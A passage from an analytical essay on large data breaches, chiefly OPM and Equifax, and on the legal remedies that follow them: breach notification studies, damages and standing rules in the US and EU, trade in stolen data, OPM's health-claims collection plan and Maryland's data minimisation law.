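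Some of the people at greatest risk were CIA officers, who were not in OPM's database because the CIA carried out its own background checks. Anyone with a list of State Department staff at the embassy in Beijing could look for names missing from the stolen data. Krebs on Security, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the CIA pulled a number of officers out of Beijing for this reason. Consent and limits on collection do not protect people who can be identified by their absence from a database.

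The government offered the victims help that was better suited to ordinary fraud. It paid for three years of identity theft protection, which Congress later extended to ten years with $5 million of insurance. By July 2015 nobody had found the data for sale. Criminals had tried to pass off other stolen records as OPM's, but researchers had traced those to different sources. Credit monitoring doesn't prevent blackmail or recruitment. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director quoted by ODNI, said the data would stay useful to the Chinese until the people in it "age off". Someone who applied for a clearance at 25 in 2014 may still have 30 years of government work ahead.

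### Weak logins and unencrypted files

The House majority's staff concluded that the breach was preventable. OPM's inspector general had criticised the agency's security for years, and at the time of the attack 99% of users needed only a password to get into its networks. Federal rules had long required multi-factor authentication, under which a stolen password is not enough without a second proof of identity, such as a smart card. The staff wrote that if OPM had fully introduced multi-factor authentication when it first learned that hackers were after background files, it could have "significantly delayed or mitigated" the breach.

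Ann Barron-DiCamillo, the head of US-CERT, testified that OPM's move to two-factor authentication had cut off the intruder's access. OPM introduced it for remote logins in early 2015, after the intruder had taken the background files and personnel records. The intruder appears to have taken the fingerprints in late March, so the change either came after that or did not yet block every route.

According to budget figures in the House report, OPM also spent only $7 million on cybersecurity in the 2015 financial year, the least of the 24 agencies listed and about 33 cents for each person in the stolen background files. Archuleta testified that OPM had put nearly $70 million into new security controls over 2014 and 2015, so the two figures must cover different spending.

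Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, refused to support the report, mainly because he thought it was too lenient on vendors. The intruder had used KeyPoint's credentials to get in, and security requirements for government contractors were inadequate. KeyPoint's chief executive answered that the employee whose credentials were used had been working on OPM's system and that he had seen no evidence that his company was responsible. The dispute made little difference to the victims, who had never chosen KeyPoint and most of whom had probably never heard of it.

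OPM had not encrypted the stolen Social Security numbers, which caused outrage in Congress. Andy Ozment, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, testified that encryption "would not have protected this data", Federal News Network reported. Encryption makes data unreadable without a key, which works well against someone who steals a disk or copies a raw file. But staff have to read the records to do their jobs, so the system decrypts them for anyone logged in with a suitable account. The intruders had such accounts, so the system would have decrypted the records for them too.

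Ozment's point holds for ordinary encryption of stored files, but other controls can still limit an intruder who has stolen passwords. A system can cap how many records one account may decrypt, or hide fields that a particular employee does not need. Archuleta said OPM was considering tools for hiding fields. In Federal Times' *OPM breach a failure on encryption, detection*, experts argued that monitoring could have caught valid credentials being used from an unusual address or in the wrong database. The security specialist Richard Bejtlich added that defenders still win if they find and contain an intruder before the data leave. OPM had about eight weeks to do that, from the second intruder's arrival on 7 May to the first copying on 3 July.

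### Would less data have made a smaller breach?

In *Breached!*, the law professors Solove and Hartzog accept that OPM's security was poor, but say its privacy practices made the damage worse. OPM kept data "seemingly forever", stored too much in one place and had no proper inventory of what it held. They argue that the breach would have done less harm if OPM had collected less data and deleted it regularly. They use the case to support a broader argument for holding less data, discussed in a later section.

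There is good evidence that OPM lacked an inventory. Nuala O'Connor, a former head of privacy at the Department of Homeland Security, said it did not have even a simple list of its servers and databases. OPM's chief information officer, Donna Seymour, told the committee that the inventory was as complete as it could be and that the inspector general's criticism dated from 2014. But at the same hearing Archuleta could not say how many people's records OPM held, although four months earlier she had written to Congress of 32 million employees and retirees. The millions of fingerprints found in archives that September also suggest that Seymour was too confident. If an agency does not know what data it holds, it cannot delete what it no longer needs or notify victims promptly.

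The complaint about central storage needs some qualification, because the intruders took data from both OPM's own network and a separate Interior Department data centre. Storing data at two sites gave little protection because OPM lacked internal barriers to stop intruders moving between the networks. The intelligence agencies had refused to merge their clearance database with OPM's because they feared hackers, and officials denied that the theft had affected it. If that is true, the separation protected the files of CIA officers, though it did not protect the cover of those in Beijing.

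On retention, Solove and Hartzog write of data going back decades. The official count of applicants covers about 14 and a half years, from 2000 to the summer of 2014, which is still a long time to keep a file on somebody who may never have got the job. No public figures show how many applications came in each year. If they were spread evenly, there would have been about 1.36 million new people a year, and the effect of a deletion rule would have been roughly this:

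| OPM deletes files after | Applicants still in the files | Applicants spared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13.6 million | 6.1 million (31%) |
| 5 years | 6.8 million | 12.9 million (65%) |

These estimates overstate how many people deletion would have protected. Many people who applied in 2003 were still in government service in 2014, and OPM would have needed their files. A better rule would count the retention period from when a person leaves government service or fails to get the post, but nobody outside the government can say how many people that would have protected. It would also have protected some of their partners. But OPM would have lost old files that let investigators compare a returning applicant's answers with earlier ones and that may help to catch a spy years later.

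Even a strict deletion rule would have left the files of current staff, whom a foreign intelligence service most wants to recruit. It would have removed the oldest files first, and Hayden remarked that the data lose their value as people age. Deletion would therefore have reduced the number of victims more than the damage to national security. That is no reason to reject it, because a clerk who left the government in 2004 has as much interest as anyone in keeping a past breakdown private.

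At the hearing, Chaffetz suggested an option between deleting files and leaving them all online when he asked why the forms of people who were not under investigation were on the network at all. OPM could have moved finished cases to storage that no remote user could reach, which would also have protected current staff between investigations. Legitimate users would have had to wait longer for old files, but reinvestigations are usually years apart. Fingerprints seem well suited to offline storage or deletion, because their main use in a background check is to search criminal records, and they are no longer needed for that once the search is done.

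The two diagnoses overlap. One of the House report's main recommendations is that agencies use Social Security numbers less, and the privacy group EPIC highlighted it in *House Report Criticizes OPM Handling of Massive Data Breach Last Year* (2016) to support its long campaign for collecting less personal data. The House report is more convincing about how the intruder got in, since a password alone was enough to log in. Retention partly explains why the number of victims was as high as 21.5 million. OPM could have fixed the logins faster than it could have sorted through 14 years of files, and that fix would have protected current staff too.

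### The lawsuit and the settlement

The Privacy Act requires agencies to safeguard their records, and it lets people sue them if an intentional or wilful violation causes actual damages. Unions and individual employees sued OPM, and some also sued KeyPoint. A federal judge dismissed the cases in 2017 because the plaintiffs had not shown an injury that gave them standing to sue. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington revived the Privacy Act claims and claims against KeyPoint.

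The parties settled for $63 million, and the judge approved the deal in 2022. The government paid $60 million and KeyPoint's successor paid the rest. People who could show that the breach had cost them money or compensable time could claim between $700 and $10,000. The fund would have come to less than $3 each if divided among all 21.5 million victims.

The sum was small partly because the Supreme Court had held in 2012 that "actual damages" under the Privacy Act means proven financial loss. An employee could claim the cost of a credit freeze, but a spouse could not claim for distress over who might have read about an old addiction. The security duty was the only rule in the Act that led to a payment, and the payment covered financial loss, the kind of harm this theft was least likely to cause.

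### OPM's plan to collect medical claims

OPM has since asked for another large store of sensitive data. It runs the health insurance programmes for federal and postal workers, which cover more than 8 million people, including retirees and relatives, but the insurers hold the medical claims. On 12 December 2025 OPM published a notice that would require about 65 insurers to send it monthly reports with medical and pharmacy claims, provider data and records of individual visits ("encounter data"). FedAgent's *Lawmakers Urge OPM to Stop Plan to Collect Federal Workers' Health Data* reported that the insurers would not have to remove names or other identifiers.

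OPM says it needs the data to make sure that the plans are competitive, good and affordable. In a privacy assessment from October 2025, it wrote that it wanted to follow individuals' records over time, detect fraud and measure the effects of new policies. Large employers often analyse claims to control costs. Jonathan Foley, who advised OPM on the programme under Presidents Obama and Biden, told KFF Health News that he saw a benefit in wider access to claims from which the insurers had removed identities.

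The agency has wanted such a database since at least 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Personnel Management's Request to Collect Claims Data* (2026) traces the earlier attempts. OPM finished building a claims warehouse in 2016, but participation was voluntary and some insurers sent nothing. By 2019 OPM and the insurers were close to an agreement on de-identified data. Around 2021 OPM replaced the warehouse and permanently deleted the claims it had received, then worked with enrolment records and aggregated pharmacy data. This history suggests that OPM could run the programme without identifiable claims, though not necessarily as well.

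Rules under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) normally require a patient's authorisation before an insurer discloses medical records. They make an exception for disclosures to agencies that oversee the health system, if the law authorises the oversight. OPM relies on this exception, so the 8 million people do not have to agree to the disclosure. In their April 2026 letter, Senators Schiff and Warner objected to the lack of individual consent and argued that the plan had no valid basis in statute.

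The legal dispute is over the wording of a federal statute, which tells OPM to make "a continuing study" of the programme and requires insurers to furnish "reasonable reports" and let OPM examine their records. The insurers' trade association argues that the duty to furnish reports does not require insurers to hand over a copy of every claim, and that OPM may examine records without being entitled to possess them. OPM reads the duty to study as authority to collect what it needs for the study. The Congressional Research Service takes no side, but it notes that Congress gave the Labor Department power to demand "any information or data" from private health plans when necessary. A court might infer that Congress would have used similar wording if it had meant to give OPM such a broad power.

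Even if the exception applies, HIPAA's data minimisation rule, called "minimum necessary", requires an insurer to make reasonable efforts to disclose no more than is needed for the purpose. OPM says it collects only what is reasonably necessary for oversight. Critics find that hard to reconcile with its request for whole claims and visit records on everyone. Sharona Hoffman, a health law scholar, told KFF Health News that encounter data could include "anything and everything", even a doctor's notes. Foley doubted that OPM could handle so much detail but thought it could easily start collecting identifiable claims.

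HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule is weaker than it sounds because an insurer may rely on a public official's statement that a request meets it, as long as that reliance is reasonable. The rule also binds the insurers but not OPM, which is not a health plan or a provider. Once OPM has the data, the Privacy Act governs them, and OPM's notice lists several "routine uses" for which it may pass records on, including to contractors.

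OPM published a revised notice on 23 June 2026, in which it now promises to "pseudonymise" the records by replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes. The full records would go first to OPM's inspector general, whose office would remove the identifying fields except the member number and pass an encrypted copy to OPM's technical staff. They would replace the member number with a code before analysts saw the records, which would still include birth years. According to FedManager's *OPM Advances Health Data Collection Plan Despite Privacy Concerns*, OPM would keep the ability to re-identify people for "authorized operational purposes", and it now also wants Medicare claims for people enrolled in both programmes.

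This would help against a curious analyst or a thief who got only the analysts' copy, but not against a thief who reached the inspector general's copy, which has the names. The intruders of 2014 had privileged accounts and moved between networks for months, so OPM can hardly assume that a thief would get only the analysts' copy. Even the coded records might not stay anonymous. Stakeholders told OPM that it could match them with what it already knows about enrollees, and whoever holds the files from 2014 could try something similar.

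OPM could reduce the risk by having insurers replace the identifiers with codes before sending any records. Analysts could still follow a person over time if all 65 insurers generated the codes the same way. To investigate someone suspected of fraud, OPM could ask the insurer for that person's records, which the statute already lets it examine. This would be slower and might miss some fraud, but the central database would hold no names.

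Many objections cite the earlier thefts. Nextgov's *Senators demand OPM withdraw plan to access feds' medical records* (2026) quotes the senators' reminder that the agency lost the records of roughly 22 million people. House Democrats wrote that in 2025 OPM had reportedly let someone connect a server of unknown origin to its network. They also cited alleged disclosures to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The senators also feared that the administration would share the claims with other agencies, as it had done with data on Medicaid patients. Such sharing would raise a purpose problem even if nobody stole the data. OPM has improved its security since 2014. By mid-2016 the agency had told Congress that all users needed two-factor authentication and that it had software to stop Social Security numbers from leaving the network without permission.

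In July, Wagner (2026) reported in *NARFE still has concerns with OPM's plan to collect employee health care* that employee groups found the changes in the revised notice insufficient. In August, the Congressional Research Service said it was unclear whether insurers were already sending the data, and it discussed a court case only as a possibility. OPM had not dropped the plan by mid-September, when Senate Democrats objected that the agency meant to store the claims for 30 years (Wagner, 2026, *Lawmakers again raise alarm over OPM's health records collection plan*).

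How long OPM stores claims matters a good deal if thefts are as hard to rule out as the national counts suggest. At an assumed risk of 2% a year, a claim kept for 30 years has a 45% chance of being in the database during at least one theft. If OPM deleted it after five years, the chance would be about 10%. Insurers would have their own copies either way, so these figures show only the risk that OPM's copy would add.

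## The Equifax breach: what the law can do once data are gone

Most of the roughly 147 million people whose data were stolen from Equifax in 2017 had never dealt with the company, whereas the people in OPM's files, or someone close to them, had filled in a form. Equifax is one of three big American credit bureaus. It gathers records of loans, credit cards and bills, and sells reports on people to businesses deciding whether to lend to, insure, rent to or hire them. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that lenders supply these records voluntarily. Borrowers cannot choose whether lenders share their records.

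Consent had little to do with Equifax's files even before the theft. Purpose limits mattered more, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lists the purposes for which a bureau may release a report, such as judging a loan application or collecting a debt. That list binds Equifax and its customers. For everyone else, the remedies left after a theft are telling the victims, letting them sue, and punishing people who use the stolen data.

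### Seventy-six days inside the network

On 8 March 2017 US-CERT published a warning about a flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building web applications. Equifax used Struts on the site where people dispute errors in their credit reports. Two days later somebody scanned the site and found the flaw. Equifax had circulated the warning among its administrators, but its mailing list was out of date and left out the people who would have installed the fix. A scan of its network a week later also failed to find the flaw. Equifax already had trouble fixing known flaws. It had adopted its first written policy on fixing them in 2015, and its own audit afterward found a backlog of more than 8,500.

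Attackers began taking data on 13 May. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them move from the three databases behind the dispute site into 48 unrelated ones, and they ran about 9,000 queries. Equifax had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic, but the digital certificate it needed had expired. GAO says it expired about ten months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) says it had been expired for 19 months. On 29 July an administrator replaced the certificate, and signs of the intruders, who had been taking data for 76 days, appeared in the traffic.

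The stolen data included names, Social Security numbers, dates of birth, addresses and some driver's licence numbers. The thieves also took about 209,000 credit card numbers and documents that 182,000 people had sent to support a dispute. Many records were fragments, so Equifax had to match them against its main credit files to work out whose they were. It announced 143 million victims on 7 September and later raised the figure twice.

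The House committee's Republican staff called the breach "entirely preventable" and partly blamed Equifax's growth strategy, because years of accumulating data had left it with systems too complicated to secure. Deleting data would have helped less than at OPM, because a credit bureau needs a name, a date of birth and some kind of number to attach a loan to the right person, and the thieves took these in bulk. Equifax had less need to keep the documents from settled disputes.

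### Why the data never turned up for sale

Stolen Social Security numbers usually end up on a criminal market. In 2019, eight experts, including some who search such markets for a living, told CNBC they had never seen the Equifax data there, Gizmodo reported. According to WTSP, CNBC had heard two explanations. Criminals may have found the data "too hot" to sell, or a foreign government may have been using it to identify people it might recruit as spies.

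In February 2020 American prosecutors backed the second explanation, at least about who was responsible. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*, a grand jury in Atlanta indicted four members of a Chinese military research institute on nine counts. The indictment alleges that they routed traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries and wiped log files daily. These allegations are unlikely to be tested at trial because China does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

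A spy service has good reasons not to commit fraud with such a file. The money would be trivial for a state, fraud would alert the victims, and a pattern of fraud could reveal who had the data. In *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*, Barr grouped the theft with those from OPM, the health insurer Anthem and the Marriott hotel chain, and said such data could help build "intelligence targeting packages". He did not explain how, but Social Security numbers are an obvious way to join the files. A clearance form from OPM, a medical claim and a list of hotel stays are more useful to a recruiter who knows all three belong to the same person.

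Barr said the United States does not normally charge foreign soldiers or intelligence officers for what they do abroad, but the indiscriminate theft of civilians' data was an exception. The economic charges, however, treated Equifax's compiled data and database designs as trade secrets, so the injured party in that part of the case was the company, not the people whose data were stolen.

Equifax (2024) still says there is no evidence that anyone has sold or used the data. The company has an interest in saying so, and fraud victims can seldom tell which of several breaches exposed their information. But the lack of any known sale in seven years fits espionage better than theft for profit.

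### What the settlement paid

In 2019 Equifax settled with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 50 states and territories, and the consumers who had sued it. It denied wrongdoing. The settlement was worth up to $700 million, including up to $425 million for the people affected. They could choose free credit monitoring or, if they already had monitoring, request up to $125 in cash.

The $125 cash offer became widely known, and millions of people visited the claims page within a week. The parties had set aside $31 million for these payments, enough to pay 248,000 people the full amount, according to Fortune (2019). The FTC told people who chose cash that they would "be disappointed" and recommended the monitoring. One reader of Krebs on Security (2022) got a check for $6.97. NBC4 WCMH-TV calculated that an average payment of $5.21 would imply almost 6 million claims, about 4%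 of the victims.

A final round of payments in late 2024 brought the total for cash benefits, out-of-pocket losses and time spent to about $70 million, or 48 cents for each person whose data were stolen. Victims who discover misuse can get free help restoring their identity, even if they never filed a claim. That help ends in January 2029, but impostors will still be able to use the stolen Social Security numbers.

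### Does telling people help?

State laws required Equifax to tell its victims about the breach, since the United States has no general federal law on breach notification. California passed the first state law in 2002. Hackers had recently broken into a state payroll database that included the legislators' own records, but chance also played a large part. Joe Simitian, one of the law's sponsors, credited "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures", among other things. Other states copied California. By the end of 2009, 45 states had such a law, and by 2018 all 50 did.

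Legislators hoped that requiring companies to notify people of data breaches would have two effects. People who knew about a theft could protect themselves, for instance with a credit freeze, which stops lenders from checking a credit file and so makes it hard for an impostor to open an account. Companies would also improve their security to avoid having to send these notices.

The fact that states adopted the laws at different times made it possible to measure the result. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used the identity theft complaints that consumers made to the FTC between 2002 and 2009. With 50 states and 16 half-year periods, they had 800 observations, and their main model was

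log(theft_st) = β₀ + β·law_st + controls_st + θ_s + λ_t + ε_st

Here theft_st is the number of complaints in state s during period t, and law_st is 1 if the state had a notification law in force and 0 if not. The term θ_s accounts for permanent differences between states, and λ_t accounts for changes that affected all states at once, such as a national news story. The controls include income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud. The coefficient β measures the remaining difference in complaints between states with and without a law.

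The comparison would be misleading if states had passed laws because identity theft was rising. The researchers found no sign that states with more identity theft acted sooner, which supports the comparison. They also used mentions of identity theft in local newspapers to check whether the laws had made people more likely to complain, and the result held.

The published estimate is that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%. A full working version by Romanosky and colleagues puts the reduction at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. When the researchers used the number of complaints per 100,000 people instead of its logarithm, the drop was about 4% and only marginally significant. Stricter laws did no better than lax ones. A 2008 version, based on fewer years of data, found no significant effect.

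The size of the effect is also puzzling. The researchers describe it as a fall in breach-related identity theft, but they measured all identity theft, and they cite estimates that breaches cause up to 35% of the cases with a known source. If the laws affected only those cases, a 6.1% drop in the total would mean that breach-related theft fell by at least 17%. That seems a large effect for a letter that most people ignore. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of 163,000 people took up free credit monitoring, and in one survey 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters. Either better security at companies caused most of the drop, or the true effect is nearer the bottom of the interval.

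Newer studies disagree. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) separates the provisions that states had added over the years. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari built a "synthetic" version from a weighted average of states that had not, with weights chosen so that its identity theft rate matched the real state's before the change. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rates afterwards.

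| Provision in state law | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify victims | −5.6% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Fixed deadline for notifying victims | −9.3% |
| Duty to notify credit bureaus | −7.7% |
| Right of victims to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for breaches the company judges low-risk | +4.9% |

The first row is close to the 2011 estimate. The larger effects for regulators and credit bureaus make sense, because they have staff to read the notice and powers to act on it. The last row is odd, since one would expect a law without that exemption to stop companies from hiding serious breaches. *Information Security Breaches* (Cate 2008) warned that people who received many notices about harmless incidents would learn to ignore all notices, and Kesari's result is consistent with that. But these are averages across states that moved in opposite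 directions, and the method depends on states without a given provision, of which there were fewer every year.

Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after the laws took effect, and no fall in misuse over the longer term. The result on breach numbers is easier to reconcile with the other studies, because companies report more breaches once the law requires it, and the extra reports could hide a real decline. Romanosky and colleagues avoided counting breaches for that reason. Greenwood and Vaaler's result on misuse contradicts the earlier work more directly. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question far from settled, which seems right. The evidence supports a modest effect on identity theft, or possibly none, and gives some reason to notify regulators as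 well as victims.

These studies measure only fraud and breaches. A person who got a letter about the Equifax breach could freeze their credit. If the data really went to Chinese military intelligence, there was little else they could do.

### How often thieves use what they take

Courts and legislators want to know how likely a stolen record is to cause harm, but the figures are poor and mostly old. Cate, writing for a policy centre at the law firm Hunton & Williams, cites a 2007 study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) of the 24 largest breaches reported in the American media between January 2000 and June 2005. GAO found that thieves had opened new accounts in victims' names after only one of the breaches and had committed fraud on existing accounts after three others. Cate also quotes Visa's estimate that criminals try to use about 2% of compromised card numbers and that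 the company blocks most attempts.

These rates are low partly because lost and stolen equipment counted as a breach. In 2006 burglars took a laptop holding the Social Security numbers and birth dates of 26.5 million veterans and soldiers from a government employee's home. They were after the laptop itself, and the FBI recovered it and concluded that nobody had opened the files. A parcel firm lost a box of backup tapes with data on millions of CitiFinancial customers, and no rise in identity theft followed. Such cases are a poor guide to the risk after an intruder has spent 76 days searching databases for Social Security numbers.

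Investigators also miss misuse they cannot trace to a breach. In a survey for the FTC, 56% of identity theft victims did not know how the thief had got their information, and someone whose number has leaked five times may never learn which leak the thief used. Fraud can also happen years later, after a study has ended.

If criminals tried to use just 2% of the records from a theft as large as Equifax's, there would be almost 3 million victims. The other 98% of people whose records were stolen could show a judge only a risk of misuse.

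### What a court counts as harm

American courts have struggled to decide whether the risk of identity theft is enough to let victims of a breach sue. The federal appeals court in Atlanta held that it was when it approved the Equifax settlement on 3 June 2021. Three weeks later the Supreme Court decided *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a case about another of the three big credit bureaus.

TransUnion had marked the files of 8,185 people as possible matches with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, using only their names. It sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the months covered by the suit. The Court ruled five to four that those 1,853 could claim damages for the false alerts, but not the other 6,332. It held that a false entry nobody outside the company had read was not a concrete injury, and that a risk of future harm could not by itself support a claim for damages,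 though it might support a request for an order to prevent the harm.

Lower courts have had to work out how the decision applies to stolen data, since the case was not about theft. The majority had compared the unread files to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer, but in a breach someone has taken the files. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a former employee of the drug research company ExecuPharm sue because a ransomware gang had published her data online. In 2023 the federal appeals court in New York went further and treated the exposure of a Social Security number to a thief as a concrete injury, much like the old wrong of publicising private facts. Other courts have looked for misuse or publication. That approach makes it hard for victims of espionage to sue, because a competent spy service would not publish the data it stole.

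In the European Union, by contrast, Article 82 of the GDPR gives compensation for "material or non-material damage", and courts have had to decide how slight that damage can be. In 2019 hackers published data on more than 6 million people from Bulgaria's tax agency. One of those people sued for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone would misuse her data, though no one had. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 (case C-340/21) that such fear can be damage if the national court finds it well founded. It also ruled that the agency had to prove its security had been adequate, although the theft alone did not prove otherwise. This burden of proof greatly helps claimants who have no access to the defendant's logs.

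In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that claimants no longer had to show they feared misuse of their data to get compensation. The case concerned data on about 533 million Facebook users, which people had collected through the site's tool for finding friends by phone number and which appeared online in 2021. The court held that losing control of the data was damage in itself, even if the loss was brief and nobody misused the data. It suggested that €100 might be a suitable amount where a claimant proved only loss of control.

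A serious argument for the American position is that if a breach only makes most people uneasy, paying all of them takes money from a school or hospital and gives it to people with no identifiable loss. The argument for the German position is that people who wait until fraud occurs may not be able to prove where it came from, so requiring proof lets the data collector keep most of the benefit of skimping on security.

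Paying €100 to each of the 147 million people affected would cost €14.7 billion, more than four times Equifax's 2017 revenue. A company facing that bill would think hard about which data it needed to keep. In practice, few people claim. If only the 6 million or so who apparently asked for cash in the Equifax settlement had claimed €100 each, the total would have been about €600 million, in the range of the actual settlement. The number of victims a case includes may matter as much as the value the court places on control over personal data. American class actions are better at including victims than most European procedures because they cover everyone who does not opt out.

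### Whether the law arrives too late

In the book where they criticise OPM, Solove and Hartzog also argue that data security law is "too reactionary", meaning that it mostly reacts to breaches that have already happened. Notification doesn't prevent or undo a breach. Authorities tend to enforce security duties only after a theft, when a fine adds a little to the company's losses. Lawsuits have done little except make breaches more expensive. The law also concentrates on the organisation that lost the data and neglects others who contributed, such as the makers of insecure software.

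GAO points out that the FTC had no power to inspect credit bureaus for compliance with the law it usually relies on in data security cases, so it typically had to wait for an incident before acting. It could not have inspected Equifax under that law in 2016 and asked about the expired certificate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did have supervisory powers over the larger credit bureaus and had begun to use them.

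The complaint about software makers fits Equifax less well. The flaw was in free software, and a fix was available before the thieves took anything. The claim that penalties after a breach change nothing is also too strong. Equifax says it has spent more than $1.5 billion on security and technology since the breach, and it might have spent less if it had only been embarrassed. The retailer TJX supports Solove and Hartzog's argument better. It put the cost of a theft of more than 47 million customer records at $178 million, and its quarterly profit was up 47% a year after it disclosed the theft.

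All these remedies apply to the organisation that lost the data, but a different part of the law applies to whoever obtains the data.

### People who buy stolen data and have to obey the law

Rules on use apply again once stolen data reach a buyer the authorities can find. That matters because an employer, a landlord, an insurer or the police can do much more with someone's secrets than most thieves can. If they could freely use stolen files, a breach would do far more harm, and thieves would have richer customers.

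Farnsworth Intelligence, an American company, tests those rules by selling hacked data. According to 404 Media's *A Startup is Selling Data Hacked from Peoples' Computers to Debt Collectors*, the data come from what the company says are more than 50 million computers infected with infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords, addresses and lists of accounts. The company offers the data to debt collectors, people going through a divorce and companies that want to poach a rival's customers. Anyone can search part of the data for as little as $50. Today's General Counsel's *US Startup Sells Stolen Data Online For a Small Fee* (2025) adds that the product contains usernames and passwords. Experts told 404 Media that the business was deeply unethical and some uses of the data probably illegal.

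Data collectors could not have prevented this theft by gathering less data or deleting it sooner, because the malware took the data from people's own computers. That leaves only rules on the people who sell and use the data.

In the EU those rules are fairly clear. A debt collector in Spain that bought the file would need a legal ground under the GDPR, and a court is unlikely to accept that its interest in finding a debtor outweighs the debtor's interest in not having stolen passwords passed around. The collector would normally have to tell the debtor within a month that it had the data and where they came from. Some countries go further and make the trade a crime. German law punishes people who acquire or pass on data that someone else obtained illegally, if they do it for gain or to cause harm. British law makes it an offence to knowingly obtain personal data without the consent of the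 organisation that controls them, or to sell data obtained that way, though that wording fits data stolen from a company database better than data stolen from a home computer.

American law has more gaps. The FTC can act against "unfair" practices, and in 2009 a federal appeals court upheld its case against Accusearch, a website that sold private phone records its researchers had obtained by deception. That precedent could help the FTC act against people who sell data stolen by malware, which looks no better. Someone who uses a purchased password to log in to another person's account would probably break the federal law against computer intrusion. But the FTC has to choose its cases, and other sellers would not take much notice until it won one against a seller of malware data.

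The Fair Credit Reporting Act offers less protection than it appears to. It covers information that a company sells for decisions about credit, insurance or employment, and a seller can try to avoid it by forbidding customers to use the data for those decisions. If the act did apply, it would prohibit using the data in most divorce cases, but it would help debtors less because it permits use for debt collection. Its purpose limits restrict what a buyer may do with the data and were not written to address whether the seller's copy was stolen.

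Criminals can also get personal data through the legal data trade. Credit bureaus pass basic identifying data on most American adults to other companies, which offer it to debt collectors, insurers and police. 404 Media found criminals getting data from this supply chain and selling a person's details for $15 in Bitcoin. When the law lets more organizations hold copies of the data, criminals have more places to steal it from.

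### Police and researchers

Police have stronger reasons to want stolen data than debt collectors do. Vice reported in 2020 that the security company SpyCloud was selling American investigators access to data from hacked websites, so they could, for example, link an anonymous account to a real name through a reused password. In 2024 another company, Recorded Future, used infostealer logs to identify about 3,300 accounts on child abuse sites and passed its findings to the police. It is hard to argue that the owners of those accounts should have been protected because a criminal had infected their computers first.

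The same database contains millions of people who are not suspected of anything, and American constitutional law does little to protect them. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let prosecutors keep papers that private parties had stolen from a man's office, because the ban on unreasonable searches restrains only the government, which had taken no part in the theft. It is harder to say that the government takes no part when it has a standing arrangement to buy from people who deal in stolen data, but courts have not settled the point. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop the police from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the bill did not pass the Senate.

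European police come under a separate directive, which allows them to process personal data only where a task requires it and sets a stricter test for sensitive data such as health records. Governments have still bought stolen files. German authorities paid an informant millions of euros for customer data taken from a bank in Liechtenstein, and in 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court allowed investigators to use it to justify a search of a suspected tax evader's home. Rules on data use apply to the police, but legislators often write exceptions for them. The German law against dealing in stolen data, passed in 2015, exempts officials who acquire data solely for purposes such as tax enforcement or prosecution.

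Researchers have the best case for an exception. In 2009 a hacker took 32 million unencrypted passwords from RockYou, a maker of games and apps for social networks, and the list became a standard tool for studying how people choose passwords. Websites now use lists of leaked passwords to stop customers from picking one that criminals already know. This makes the people on those lists safer, though no one asked them or could have found them all to ask. Passwords without names also reveal very little about any individual, unlike medical claims or messages between students.

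American rules for research on human subjects rely mainly on review by an ethics board, and they exempt studies of identifiable information that is publicly available. A stolen file that anyone can download may meet that description, though the people in it are unlikely to consider it public. The GDPR restricts research less than marketing. It treats research as compatible with the purpose for which data were originally collected, which helps a hospital that wants to study its own records but does not clearly give a university a legal ground for downloading someone else's. The university would have to show that its study served a public task or a legitimate interest, and that it had removed any identifying details it did not need.

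A university that breaks these rules usually leaves evidence because it publishes a paper describing what it did. But an employer who searches the same file for an applicant's name can reject the applicant without mentioning the search.

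## Maryland's limit on collection and the case for holding less data

Regulators will rarely catch an employer who searches stolen data. A limit on collection is easier to enforce because it applies before any theft, to a company regulators can identify. Most American states with a general privacy law nominally have such a limit. Maryland's is unusual because a company cannot loosen it by rewriting its privacy notice.

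### What a company may collect in Maryland

The *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* took effect on 1 October 2025. It applies to businesses and non-profits that handled the personal data of at least 35,000 Maryland residents in the previous year, or of at least 10,000 if they earned more than 20% of their revenue from selling such data. These organisations may collect ordinary personal data only as far as is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a specific product or service the consumer has requested.

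A stricter test applies to sensitive data, which include health, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, immigration status, fingerprints, anything about a child, and a person's location to within 1,750 feet (about 530 metres). A collector may gather, use or share such data only if doing so is "strictly necessary" for what the consumer requested, and may not sell them at all.

Consent does not exempt a company from Maryland's rules on sensitive data. Legislators deleted a reference to consent from the "strictly necessary" rule before they passed the bill. *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance*, a column by lawyers in Bloomberg Government, warns companies that updating their disclosures will not be enough. A company still needs consent before using ordinary data for a purpose incompatible with the ones it disclosed.

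According to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Data Privacy in Maryland*, a business can judge what data is reasonably necessary for a product by how a reasonable consumer would expect the business to use that data. The guidance does not explain how much stricter the "strictly necessary" standard is.

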